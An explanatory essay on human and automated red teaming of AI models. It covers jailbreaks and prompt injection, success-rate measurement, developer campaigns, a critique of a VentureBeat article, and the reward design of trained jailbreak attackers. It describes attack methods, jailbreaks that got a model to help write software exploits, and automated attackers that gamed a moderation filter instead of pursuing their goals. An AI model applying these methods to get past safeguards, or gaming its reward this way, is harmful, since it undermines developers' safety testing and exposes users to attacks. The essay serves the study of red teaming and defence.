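# Human judgement in AI red teaming, and the business case for paying for it

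## What AI red teaming is and where people take part

AI red teaming is structured adversarial testing of an AI model, or of a product built around one, to find its flaws. The work can be done by people (red teamers), software, or both. Some developers keep it in-house, and some also bring in outsiders, which is called external red teaming. Either way, the work is organised into campaigns, each with a set scope, team, model version and form of report.

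The name "red teaming" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s, when independent evaluators played the attacker against classified systems, and AI developers borrowed it from there. Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming has lost part of the original practice, because military red teams questioned the assumptions behind a plan before anyone acted on it, whereas most AI red teams test a model that has already been built.

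Red teaming also differs from benchmarking. A benchmark asks every model the same fixed questions and produces a score, while a red team looks for failures that nobody has written a question for yet. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) includes this distinction among its eight lessons.

### Attacks, graders and success rates

Jailbreaks and prompt injections come up constantly in AI red teaming. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to break its rules, for instance by giving advice on committing a crime. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and those instructions lead the model away from what the user wanted. The result can look harmless. A sensible answer that includes a link the user didn't ask for still counts as the result of an attack.

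Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that this makes prompt injection awkward to score. A general filter for offensive text can catch many successful jailbreaks, but no general filter can catch injections, because the same answer may be right for one user's request and wrong for another's.

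The grader is the person or program that decides whether an attack worked, and the choice of grader can determine the result. Beutel and colleagues trained one automated attacker whose jailbreaks succeeded 96% of the time according to a general moderation filter. When they instead checked whether each attack had achieved its assigned goal, the success rate was zero. The attacker had found a way to trigger the filter and repeated it regardless of its instructions.

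Attack success rate, the usual headline number, can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of tasks in which at least one attempt works. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts work, spread over 40 tasks. The rate is 5% by attempt and 40% by task. A reader who is not told which measure is used can badly misjudge how safe the model is.

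### One test from start to finish

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that reads a customer's e-mail, opens the web pages linked in it and can send replies. (The company is imaginary; the practices below are not.)

Somebody first has to decide what to worry about and write it down as a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want and what access they have. Here it might describe a stranger who can send the customer an e-mail, has no other access, and wants the assistant to forward private messages. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI's own staff set the first priorities, because they know the model best, and outside experts then broaden or refine them. Software can suggest goals for an attacker, but a person normally chooses among them.

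*Security practices in AI development* (2025) draws on earlier work by Feffer and colleagues to argue that the freedom to adjust threat models can reduce red teaming to "a mere security theater". For example, a company that assumes a weak attacker can truthfully report a strong defence.

The company must also choose which version of the assistant to test. An early version without safeguards shows what the underlying model can do, but the findings may be out of date by launch. Only the live product has exactly the protections customers get, but customers are already using it by then. Ahmad and colleagues describe these trade-offs and recommend no single answer.

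The next step is the attack. In manual testing, a red teamer writes the hostile e-mails. In automated testing, another model generates them, perhaps by the thousand. In mixed testing, a person writes a few examples, called seeds, and software turns each into many variants. OpenAI did this for its image generator, DALL-E 3, using red teamers' prompts as seeds and GPT-4 to produce more.

If the attacks form a fixed list, no person is needed to run them, because a script can send each one and record the reply. A tester working by hand writes the attacks while running them. The tester reads a refusal, guesses what caused it, and changes the next message. Automated attackers can also adjust to failure, so the open question is whether people adjust better, or at least differently.

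Then a person or a program judges the results. Some of this is mechanical, because a log will show whether a private message left the mailbox. It is harder to decide whether the assistant has leaked a private message if it quotes it to a colleague who was copied into the thread. A software grader can apply a rule once somebody has written it. Ahmad and colleagues describe the awkward step before that, in which a team works out whether an existing policy covers the example and, if none does, whether to write a new one or change the behaviour they want from the model. Their example is GPT-4o's speech mode, which testers found would occasionally imitate the user's voice when answering. This could enable fraud and also makes for a bad product, and a grader that checked only for forbidden content could have missed it.

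However, people won't always be reliable graders. Ahmad and colleagues expect that graders will need more and more expertise to tell whether an answer is dangerous as models grow more capable.

The team then ranks its findings by severity, because it can rarely fix everything at once. OpenAI's red teamers may mark each finding low, medium or high and add notes on how they decided. VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, reported that outside testers submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that acts on a user's behalf, and that 16 of them exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. Somebody had to set those thresholds, and different ones could have changed the count.

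Engineers then fix the problems they have chosen to address. In early work on DALL-E, red teamers found a class of inputs that got past the defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI reinforced those defences before release. The last step is to test again, to see whether the fix works and whether it has broken anything else. A team can also turn the red teamers' examples into an automatic evaluation and run it cheaply on every later version. Majumdar and colleagues write that red teaming in effect becomes "a merely performative exercise" without this cycle of tracking, ranking, fixing and checking.

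A process is human-in-the-loop when a machine runs part of it and a person decides or judges at stated points. Nearly every red-teaming campaign fits this definition, since someone approves the goals of even a fully automated attacker. The label therefore means little unless those points are specified. Inventing a new kind of attack is a very different contribution from checking a sample of a grader's verdicts, and evidence that one is worth paying for is not evidence about the other.

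### VentureBeat's two claims

VentureBeat used another term, "human-in-the-middle", for a design that combines human expertise and "contextual intelligence" with AI-based testing. The term appeared in an article about two papers that OpenAI released together on 21 November 2024, Ahmad and colleagues' account of external red teaming and Beutel and colleagues' study of automated attackers. It means roughly what Ahmad and colleagues call mixed methods. It is not a standard term, and it is unrelated to the "man-in-the-middle" attack in network security, where an intruder secretly intercepts messages between two parties and reads or alters them.

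The VentureBeat article can be dated to 2025 because it places Anthropic's red-teaming guidelines in "June of last year", and the reference list in Ahmad and colleagues' paper dates Anthropic's publication on the subject to June 2024.

The article makes two claims worth testing. The first is that human judgement adds something that automated attacks lack; VentureBeat calls human expertise "crucial for in-depth testing" even though it is costly. The second is about money. VentureBeat tells security leaders that going "all-in" on red teaming brings "practical, competitive dividends", and that heavy investment has tangible benefits in "any organization". Red teaming might make an organisation more secure, and so reduce its own losses, without helping it against its rivals, so the claim that it brings a competitive advantage is the stronger one.

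VentureBeat offers little support for that stronger assertion. The section under the heading about dividends lists other organisations that have published red-teaming frameworks (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the US standards institute NIST) and describes how OpenAI recruits testers. It gives no figures for revenue, customers or avoided losses. The list slightly weakens the claim, because a practice that all the leading firms have adopted is unlikely to give any one of them an advantage. Elsewhere the article cites a forecast of growth in AI spending and a Gartner survey about how many organisations keep red teams, but neither measures a return. As quoted in Picus Security's *Redefine Red Teaming with BAS and CTEM*, the survey concerns security operations in general.

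### The article against the papers

That leaves the two papers to carry the argument, and they carry much less of it than VentureBeat suggests.

VentureBeat quotes Ahmad and colleagues as saying that a defence becomes "significantly more resilient" when targeted human insight complements automated testing, and that external specialists often surface "hidden attack paths". Neither sentence is in the preprint of their paper. VentureBeat also quotes the automated red-teaming paper as saying that OpenAI's method is "driving continuous improvement in adversarial testing", but that sentence is not in the main text or appendices of Beutel and colleagues' preprint. OpenAI's own copies of the papers, which it linked to when it announced them, could be worded differently. Unless someone finds the quotations there, it is safest to treat all three as VentureBeat's paraphrase and give them no weight as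 statements by OpenAI.

VentureBeat makes a smaller mistake in crediting OpenAI with the definition of red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". Ahmad and colleagues were quoting the US government's 2023 executive order on AI. In a submission to NIST, OpenAI defined red teaming in terms of probing systems and products for harmful capabilities.

VentureBeat's account of the automated attacker has larger problems. It describes GPT-4T as a specialised variant of GPT-4 built to produce adversarial scenarios. In the paper, GPT-4T is GPT-4 Turbo, and it is the model under attack. The attackers are separate models about the size of the older GPT-3.5. The mistake is understandable, because GPT-4 Turbo also drafts goals for the attackers to pursue, and OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), which announced both papers, emphasises that role.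 VentureBeat also misdescribes the "auto-generated rewards" as a running score of red teams' partial successes. Beutel and colleagues have a language model write a criterion for each goal. The criterion becomes a yes-or-no question about the target's reply (does this text urge daily exercise?), and the attacker's reward depends on the answer.

VentureBeat presents the method as combining human insights with AI-generated attacks, but Beutel and colleagues describe their attacker as based fully on models. Although people wrote some of its starting material, including an existing collection of human red teamers' attempts, no red teamer works alongside it and no experiment compares the two. Their paper therefore cannot show that adding people makes testing better.

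Ahmad and colleagues argue for using human testers. They say that outsiders bring knowledge of regional politics, medicine or law that a developer may lack, that human testing is most useful where no reliable benchmark exists yet, and that independent testers make the results easier to trust. In the announcement, OpenAI adds that software alone might fall short because automated attackers tend to either repeat known tactics or produce novel attacks that fail. The first claim therefore represents OpenAI's view fairly, although its phrase "human-in-the-middle" appears in neither paper. But these are a developer's reasons, supported by examples it chose from its own campaigns rather than by measurement.

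The papers offer no support for the competitive case. Ahmad and colleagues claim no commercial return. The only competitive advantage they discuss belongs to the red teamers, and they list it as a risk because early access to a model may give red teamers an unfair start in research or business. They also warn that this form of red teaming takes a lot of time and money, and that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to use it effectively at scale, which is hard to reconcile with VentureBeat's "any organization".

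OpenAI comes closer to a commercial claim in an update on its joint testing with government institutes in the United States and Britain, where it lists "increasing adoption of AI" among the results. This is the company's own assertion, and it concerns AI in general. If safer products make customers more willing to buy AI, OpenAI's rivals gain too.

Either claim could still be true even if the article misquotes its sources, and both are plausible enough to need evidence of their own.

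For the first, the most direct evidence would come from testing people and software against the same model, with the same budget and grader, and counting what each found that the other missed. Developers' accounts are weaker evidence, because a developer can show that a person found a flaw without showing that software would have missed it. Experiments with automated attackers show how far software gets towards goals it has been given, but not who would think of those goals. Studies of red teamers show what their judgement consists of and how much it varies between people.

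The second claim needs different evidence. Incident reports can show that a flaw got past testing, but they seldom show how many flaws testing stopped. Economic models can work out when another round of testing is worth its price, but only by assuming how likely an attack is and what it would cost. The competitive case needs market data on whether buyers choose or pay more for seriously tested products, and whether firms that test more go on to gain customers. Even a clear correlation would need careful interpretation, because the firms with the most customers can also best afford large red teams.

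## Developers' own accounts of testing with people

Most of what outsiders know about human red teaming comes from the companies that pay for it. OpenAI has brought in outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and Ahmad and colleagues described in 2024 how it runs a red-teaming campaign. Microsoft's red team published its lessons in January 2025. Both accounts are best read as history, because the models they cover are now old. The system cards of 2026 (documents that developers publish with a model about its abilities, risks and tests) describe software doing much more of the attacking.

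### How OpenAI sets up a campaign

OpenAI's staff begin by asking what they don't know about a model and who might misuse it, then recruit people who could find out. Ahmad and colleagues want each area of testing to start from a hypothesis about "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what". For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it worried more about misleading images and bias in how the pictures represent people, so it needed testers with different experience.

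The early teams were small. In the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from an industry body for AI developers, OpenAI reports recruiting 41 researchers and professionals in fields from nuclear risk to education to test GPT-4. Microsoft assigned more than 20 of its own experts to test the raw GPT-4 model, then more than 50 to test Bing Chat, the search assistant it built on GPT-4. The Bing Chat group worked in weekly sprints from a list of known risks and still found new ones.

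Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over six months of 2023, and it had to teach them how to jailbreak its models. The experts were valuable because they could tell whether an answer about biology was accurate and dangerous. Getting the model to give such an answer is a separate skill, and a company that pays for "human judgement" should know which of the two it is buying.

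OpenAI then chooses what the testers may use. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access:

| Version under test | What testers can learn | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | Early signs of what the model can do, in time to shape its safety training | Safety of the eventual product; some abilities that appear only after further training |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | How well the model itself refuses, and what further training has added | Safety of the eventual product |
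| Unreleased model with safeguards in and around it | How some of the surrounding protections hold up | Possibly the systems that detect abuse and act against users |
| Released product | How the whole product behaves, including connected tools | The chance to fix a flaw before customers meet it |

Ahmad and colleagues warn that the models in the top row, which have no safeguards, are harder to use and generally don't show the full extent of what they could do. A campaign run only at that stage could therefore understate the danger.

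The third row affects how to read success rates. A tester of the imaginary e-mail assistant might find a hostile message that works on the twentieth attempt, but on the live product, the company might have suspended the sender after the fifth. Someone testing an unreleased version can't know this, and may report a weakness that a real attacker would never get to use. The company could also underestimate a weakness by counting on monitoring that nobody has tested.

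OpenAI often gives red teamers open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks. For a more structured test, it may specify the topics, the threat models and the format for reporting findings. The interface also affects how people test. Testers with programming access can run many attacks by script, while those using the finished product behave more like customers. Interfaces built for collecting feedback can show several answers to the same prompt side by side. In the fourth phase of testing for GPT-4o, OpenAI had red teamers hold live spoken conversations with the model through its iOS app.

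### What the testers found

The best of OpenAI's examples comes from the GPT-4o campaign, in which the model occasionally imitated a user's own voice. A transcript of such an answer could look normal, because the fault is in the sound. OpenAI then built an evaluation that detects when the model departs from its preset voice. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the testers had a range of voices and accents, and OpenAI also used their recordings to help evaluate the model's performance and refusals with different speakers.

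The testers noticed a problem that nobody had yet written a check for. A program can easily compare two voices once somebody thinks to ask for it. Perhaps a general search for odd audio, run over thousands of machine-generated conversations, would have found the fault for less money. Ahmad and colleagues do not report trying this, and nearly every developer's account has the same gap.

The o1 case provides less evidence. Scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments and where they fell short, including on laboratory safety. OpenAI says testers in the same campaign also examined the models' resistance to jailbreaks, their responses to prompts about planning real-world attacks, and their abilities in AI research. Ahmad and colleagues describe the scientists' task but not their findings. The case is therefore evidence of little more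 than OpenAI's plausible belief that it needed specialists to judge specialist answers.

Some findings help a developer decide what to measure next. GPT-4's testers discovered that the model could encrypt and decrypt text. OpenAI then studied whether it could encrypt or compress a passage so that another model could recover it.

### From a few prompts to a repeatable test

With DALL-E 3, OpenAI turned red teamers' findings into tests it could rerun cheaply. Ahmad and colleagues say that open-ended testing exposed gaps in three areas: images that could spread misinformation, jailbreaks that produced sexually explicit images, and images of self-harm. OpenAI chose narrower topics within these areas and had GPT-4 write more prompts like the red teamers' own.

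In DALL-E 3, a language model sits between the user and the image generator and writes the request that the generator receives. If a user's request breaks the rules, the language model should refuse it or rewrite it to make it acceptable. To grade this, OpenAI used another GPT-4 program as a classifier to check that the language model had done one or the other before DALL-E 3 generated an image. Because the check covers the language model's response rather than the image, a request that reads innocently but produces a bad picture could pass.

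People did the early, open-ended testing, and software wrote variations on their prompts and did most of the grading. That is a sensible way to use expensive testers, but it affects what the resulting score means. If red teamers leave 40 useful prompts and GPT-4 writes 100 variants of each, the company has 4,000 tests, and a model that passes 99% of them sounds very safe. Yet the tests may contain little more than 40 ideas, all of which the developer already knew about, so the model could pass every test and still fail on a new idea.

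Microsoft used its testers in the same way on Bing Chat. According to the Frontier Model Forum case study, the weekly sprints did not replace measurement at scale, but the testers' examples were the starting point for the datasets Microsoft used for that measurement. Google DeepMind is less favourable to manual testing in the same collection, warning that the results depend on the tester's creativity and that this could lead to critical oversights. The four developers who contributed to the collection did not agree on how far to rely on people.

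### Microsoft's case for people

By October 2024 Microsoft's red team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. There were too many products and possible failures to test everything by hand. The team built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that writes variants of prompts, runs known attack strategies and scores the replies. The team says in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that this automation covered more of the risks than manual work could. A model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, so learning how often it fails requires sending the prompt repeatedly, which automation does better than a single tester.

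The team's next lesson is that the human element is "crucial". The team thinks software should not take over some jobs, such as deciding which risks come first, designing attacks that pass through several parts of a product, and defining new kinds of harm. Its other reasons for relying on people are their specialist knowledge, cultural competence and emotional intelligence.

The best-supported reason to use people is their specialist knowledge. Microsoft's team found that language models are good at simple grading tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and questions about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In several operations, the team had to call in experts to assess material that neither its own staff nor a language model could judge. It published no error rates for the language models' grading, so there is no way to tell how much of the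 problem remains with the stronger models of 2026.

In its one reported experiment on culture, the team found less of a problem than it had expected. It tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 language models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over "surprisingly well", even though the later stage of training had used only English. This only partly weakens the team's argument, because the team is also concerned that societies define harm differently and that a test translated from English will miss those differences. It also says that languages with less training data need separate study.

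Microsoft illustrates the need for emotional intelligence with a chatbot talking to someone in distress. Red teamers held long conversations with it, playing people who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or said they intended to harm themselves. The company is developing guidelines with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine to help testers tell acceptable replies from risky ones. The team says that "only human operators" can assess the full range of interactions people might have with these systems. The case is weak evidence for that claim, because it includes no count of failures and no comparison with a software grader. It does clearly show that there was no finished standard for a grader to apply.

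Another of its cases shows more clearly which parts of the work need human judgement. To look for gender bias in an image generator, the team wrote descriptions of people at work, such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying their gender. It sent each description to the generator 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. Repeating the prompts needs no judgement, but choosing the scenes does, because somebody must already suspect that the images of secretaries and bosses will differ in gender. Labelling is the part that software could most easily take over.

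Microsoft's team also reports that simple, manually written attacks often work as well as, and sometimes better than, automated methods that calculate an attack from the model's internal mathematics. Those methods take a lot of computing power and usually need full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. The comparison doesn't show that people outperform automation in general, because other automated attackers write messages as a person would, and PyRIT includes several of them.

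Some of the cases have little to do with human judgement. In one, the team found that a video-processing product ran an outdated component with a known type of flaw that might have let an attacker reach internal systems. Microsoft updated the component and isolated it. This was worth doing, but a routine inventory of old software might also have revealed the problem.

### The limits OpenAI listed, and what became of them

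Ahmad and colleagues are candid about the weaknesses of their method, and the records of 2026 show how some of those weaknesses have developed. (They also list psychological harm to testers, which belongs with the studies of the people who do this work.)

The clearest drawback of testing with people is the time and money it takes. Ahmad and colleagues therefore call it critical to turn the results of human campaigns into reusable evaluations wherever possible. They also hope that better automated testing will free people to work where they add the most. So even as they make OpenAI's case for human testers, they assume that the company will use them sparingly.

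Findings also go out of date. A developer may update a model many times after a campaign ends, and an old result can then overstate or understate the risk. Developers can keep the old attacks and rerun them on newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company tried previously known jailbreaks against its new flagship model and found no material regressions. Such retests help catch old faults that return, but they don't cover abilities the model has gained since the original testing.

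A red-teaming campaign can create what OpenAI calls an information hazard. If testers find a jailbreak that few people know about, a careless report could reveal it to criminals. Developers respond by restricting access and publishing less, which is reasonable but makes their accounts harder to check. For Astra, OpenAI published a summary of its safeguards and kept the detail in an internal report. Outsiders can see that testing found something, but they must largely rely on the company's judgement of how serious it was.

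The last limit, that graders need more expertise as models improve, is the most awkward for relying on people. The Astra card includes a measure of how far this has gone. The nonprofit SecureBio supplied 322 questions on solving problems in virology experiments, on which 36 virology experts had averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning level at 31%, about the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, and Astra scored 55.8%. The test is multiple-choice, so it can't fully represent laboratory work, and the scoring is harsh, since an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false one. But if a model beats most specialists on questions in their own field, a developer will struggle to find people who can reliably mark its answers.

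Experts are still useful as graders, however. On another SecureBio test, a version of Astra without its usual refusals gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both criteria. SecureBio's experts then reviewed the answer and raised doubts about its efficiency and reliability, so it was unclear whether the idea would work in practice. The score alone would have made the result look more alarming than the experts thought it was.

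### The division of labour in 2026

OpenAI made DALL-E 3's tests by expanding a set of prompts from people. For one of Astra's main jailbreak tests, it had attacker models write the prompts. Half of them came from a model it had kept out of training, to test whether Astra's defences worked against an unfamiliar attacker. OpenAI still uses human findings, but people are now one source of hard examples among several. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company says Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests taken from real use and from "adversarial human red-teaming".

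One measured part of the automated jailbreak testing used an estimated 200,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or about 23 years of computing on a single chip. This counts only the computing for the model under attack, not for the attackers. The searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws), and OpenAI added protections against those jailbreaks.

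Four private red-teaming organisations also tried to jailbreak Astra, combining human expertise with automated methods. OpenAI gave them more than a customer would get, including information about which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI judged each jailbreak by how much forbidden behaviour it allowed and whether the model could still do the task well, since an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that leaves the model incompetent. The four organisations found no jailbreak that met these criteria.

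Software found jailbreaks where the outside teams found none, but the two results aren't comparable. OpenAI's internal attackers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, and the outside teams could not. The outside teams also used software. OpenAI doesn't say whether it held both efforts to the same criteria, or whether it had already fixed the jailbreaks from its own searches when the outside teams began.

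A count of zero also means little without a measure of effort, and OpenAI described the four engagements without giving the number of testers or the hours they worked. It disclosed more about an earlier model, GPT-5, whose system card, as VentureBeat reports it, described more than 5,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 external testers, or roughly twelve hours each. The total is respectable, but most of those testers can't have worked much more than a day or two. The UK's AI Security Institute, which examined whether Astra's reasoning would remain open to monitoring, said that its testing time was limited and that it could not complete part of its planned work.

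OpenAI gave people a different job in its assessment of Astra's own hacking ability, which tested what the model can do to other software, not how easily someone can jailbreak it. The assessment contains the clearest recent description of what a human partner normally contributes. OpenAI says that in most security research with AI agents, a person directs the work, supplies knowledge and ideas, points the agent at a part of the target they know, and stops it from following dead ends. For this assessment, OpenAI banned all of that and allowed its experts only to supervise for safety and check the results.

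Astra still produced a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release, the one people use. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra evidently did not need ideas from people, but it was useful to have the experts check its work, because otherwise OpenAI would have reported a success against a weaker target than it thought. OpenAI reports no matching run in which experts were allowed to help, so this test does not show how much time their guidance would have saved.

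People also shape the tests before any attack begins, and if they choose poorly, even 200,000 GPU-hours of attacks will test the wrong things. OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity specialists to help decide which biological threats to prepare for and how to measure them. It surveyed 14 outside experts when it set a provisional danger level for one new biology test. Specialists in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples it uses to evaluate its misuse monitor.

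Anthropic also included an external red-teaming benchmark and a live bug bounty in a system card of May 2026, and covered external red teaming and a bounty in another card published in June. A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report, so if a developer published its payouts and the number of valid reports, readers could work out roughly what a human finding costs. They couldn't work this out from hours of testing, because a tester may spend a hundred hours and find nothing.

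Google has published less useful information. In its model card for the older Gemini 3, it called the model "our most secure model yet" and claimed better resistance to prompt injection than earlier models, but VentureBeat found that the card gave no absolute success rates for attacks on the model's different uses. Buyers can't judge from this relative claim whether the remaining risk is small.

Even precise figures can mislead when readers compare them directly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the security firm Gray Swan's prompt-injection test gave a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI reports 8.5% after 15 attempts for Astra on a Gray Swan benchmark, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Although the outside tester and the number of attempts are the same, these figures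 show that Opus 5 is about four times as safe only if both models faced the same attacks with comparable safeguards switched on. OpenAI's figure comes from 1,810 attacks selected from contests in the first half of 2026. A fixed collection measures resistance only to attacks that somebody has already found, not to the new ones that people are supposed to be hired to think of.

VentureBeat earlier compared Anthropic's reported 96% prevention rate for prompt injections in tool use with an independent assessment by Fujitsu, in which about 20% of the injections tested worked on GPT-5. It acknowledged that the metrics and attack methods differed, but still suggested that the gap showed Anthropic's products were better hardened. They may well be, but comparing a company's test of its own model with an outsider's test of a rival's model can't establish that.

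## Experiments with automated attackers

Developers' accounts seldom show what software would have found without people. Experiments with automated attackers help show this because researchers can remove a human contribution and measure the effect. Usually, one language model writes an attack, a second model (the target) replies, and a grader scores the reply. Training then makes the attacker better at whatever the grader rewards, which may differ from what the researchers wanted.

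### The first trained attackers

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used DeepMind's Gopher model to attack a chatbot also built on Gopher. They were looking for questions that drew offensive replies, and they trained a smaller model to grade the replies. At first they only prompted the attacker to list questions to ask someone. It generated half a million questions without anyone writing one by hand, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew replies that the grader classified as offensive.

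They then tried reinforcement learning, with the grader's score as the reward. The attacker writes questions, the target answers them, and training makes the attacker more likely to write questions like those that scored well. But once one kind of question scores higher than the rest, each round makes it more common, and nothing in the training pushes the attacker to find a second kind.

Perez and colleagues limited this by penalising the attacker for drifting too far from how it wrote before this training. With the weakest penalty they tried, over 40% of the attacker's questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human testers. The 78% figure therefore applies only to the weakest penalty.

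Even so, the team saw its method as a complement to manual testing. About 36% of the human testers' questions were themselves offensive, against 2.3% for the untrained attacker and at most 19% for the reinforcement-learning versions. People more often provoked the chatbot, while the software more often found innocent-looking questions that led to bad replies. Testers who ask in different ways may well find different flaws, though the evidence for this is indirect because it compares the questions and not the flaws they exposed.

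### How OpenAI's 2024 method works

Prompting alone gave varied attacks that mostly failed, and reinforcement learning gave successful attacks that were mostly alike. Beutel and colleagues tried to get attacks that were both varied and successful by using one model to produce varied goals and training another with reinforcement learning to reach them.

For prompt injection, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo a few sample goals and asked it for many more. For jailbreaks, they used a language model to convert an existing collection of human red teamers' attempts into about 5,000 training goals. Each goal consists of an instruction for the attacker and a criterion for the grader. The attacker also gets an example attack for each goal. These examples are varied but rarely work, and training is meant to make the attacks more successful.

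The success score is the probability that the grader answers "yes" to the criterion's question. In the jailbreak experiments, the researchers also wanted replies that broke general content rules, so they averaged this probability with the score from OpenAI's moderation filter.

During training, the attacker gets five attempts at each goal. It can see its earlier attempts and their scores, and it gets a higher reward for a new attempt that differs from them. To measure the difference, software converts each attack into a long list of numbers (an embedding), so that similar texts get similar lists. Beutel and colleagues subtract the part of each list that reflects the goal and compare what remains, which they treat as the attack's style. Without this step, the same trick applied to car theft and to money laundering would count as two different attacks because the topics differ.

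The diversity score is one minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. If a new attempt has similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 to the three before it, it scores 0.1. (The researchers also adjust for the number of earlier attempts.) Only the closest match counts, so the attacker can't get a high score for nearly copying one earlier attempt, even if the new attempt is very different from the others.

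The whole reward is a product:

R = R_success × R_fewshot × R_diversity × R_length

R_fewshot rewards attacks that resemble the example attack supplied with the goal. Because the examples vary, this stops the attacker from using the same attack for every goal. R_fewshot applies only to the first attempt at a goal, and R_diversity applies only to later ones. On each attempt, the researchers hold the unused term constant. R_length penalises long attacks, because otherwise the attacker could make its attempts look different by padding them with irrelevant text.

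A made-up example shows why the researchers multiplied the terms. Take three later attempts at one goal, with the few-shot and length terms both equal to 1:

| Attempt | Success | Diversity | Average of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of an attack that worked | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| New idea that fails | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Fairly new idea that partly works | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

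An average would give all three the same reward, so the attacker could keep copying itself without losing any. The product rewards the third about five times as much as the other two. It also gives the attacker more reward for improving its weaker score. For the near-copy, raising success from 0.95 to 1.00 adds only 0.0025 to the product, while raising diversity from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.0475, or 19 times as much.

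Because the terms are multiplied, one term near zero brings the whole reward close to zero and leaves the attacker with little to learn from. The researchers cared less about length than about the other aims, so they kept the length term between 0.5 and 1. An overlong attack therefore loses at most half its reward.

### What the attackers achieved

Beutel and colleagues tested five jailbreak attackers and a variant of their full method on GPT-4 Turbo, averaging the results over ten attempts at each goal. An attempt counted as successful if the moderation filter flagged the reply.

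| Attacker | Success | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prompting, no training | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| "Curiosity" method from earlier research | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goal-specific graders, trained on single attempts | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Full method | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method's success rate is 17 percentage points lower than that of plain reinforcement learning, but its attacks are seven times as diverse. When attacks were judged by their assigned goals, the success rate was zero for plain reinforcement learning, as described earlier, 3% for the full method, and 15% for the simpler version with goal-specific graders. So most of the full method's successes were replies that the filter flagged but that had little to do with what the attacker was supposed to obtain.

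The reward formula may explain this. It multiplies the four main terms, but in the jailbreak experiments the success term is an average of two scores, one from a moderation filter and one for achieving the goal. An attack that fully triggers the filter but ignores its goal therefore still scores 0.5 for success. Beutel and colleagues report that the attackers often ended up pursuing the filter's score and largely ignoring the goal. They note that these two scores could also be multiplied, though this would change how the attacker learns.

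*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes a later system that, unlike OpenAI's formula, multiplies scores at this step. The language model GPT-4.1 scores each reply from 0 to 10 for relevance to the goal, for harm and for detail. The reward is the relevance score times the sum of the other two, divided by 200. A harmful, detailed reply that is barely relevant (1, 10 and 10) gets 0.1, while a relevant reply of middling harm and detail (10, 5 and 5) gets 0.5. This closes the gap in OpenAI's formula, but the reward still depends entirely on one model's scores.

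OpenAI's method did better on prompt injection, where the yes-or-no grader alone decided success. The full method succeeded 35% of the time, against 2% for one-shot prompting, and its attacks were nearly as diverse (0.20 against 0.23). The researchers had trained this attacker on web pages and tested it on the results of software calls, so its training carried over to a new setting.

People also need to check the diversity figures. The "curiosity" attacker penalises attacks that resemble earlier batches, and scored four times as high on diversity as plain reinforcement learning. But when Beutel and colleagues read its attacks, they found them "fairly uniform to the human eye". A company that bought an automated attacker because of its diversity score could end up with many rewordings of the same idea.

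### Why the attacks keep narrowing

The problem persists in 2026. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together and rewarded the attacker only for success. In three runs, the attacks kept between 61% and 63% of the untrained attacker's variety, while their success rate continued to rise. Someone watching only the success rate would have thought the testing was steadily improving.

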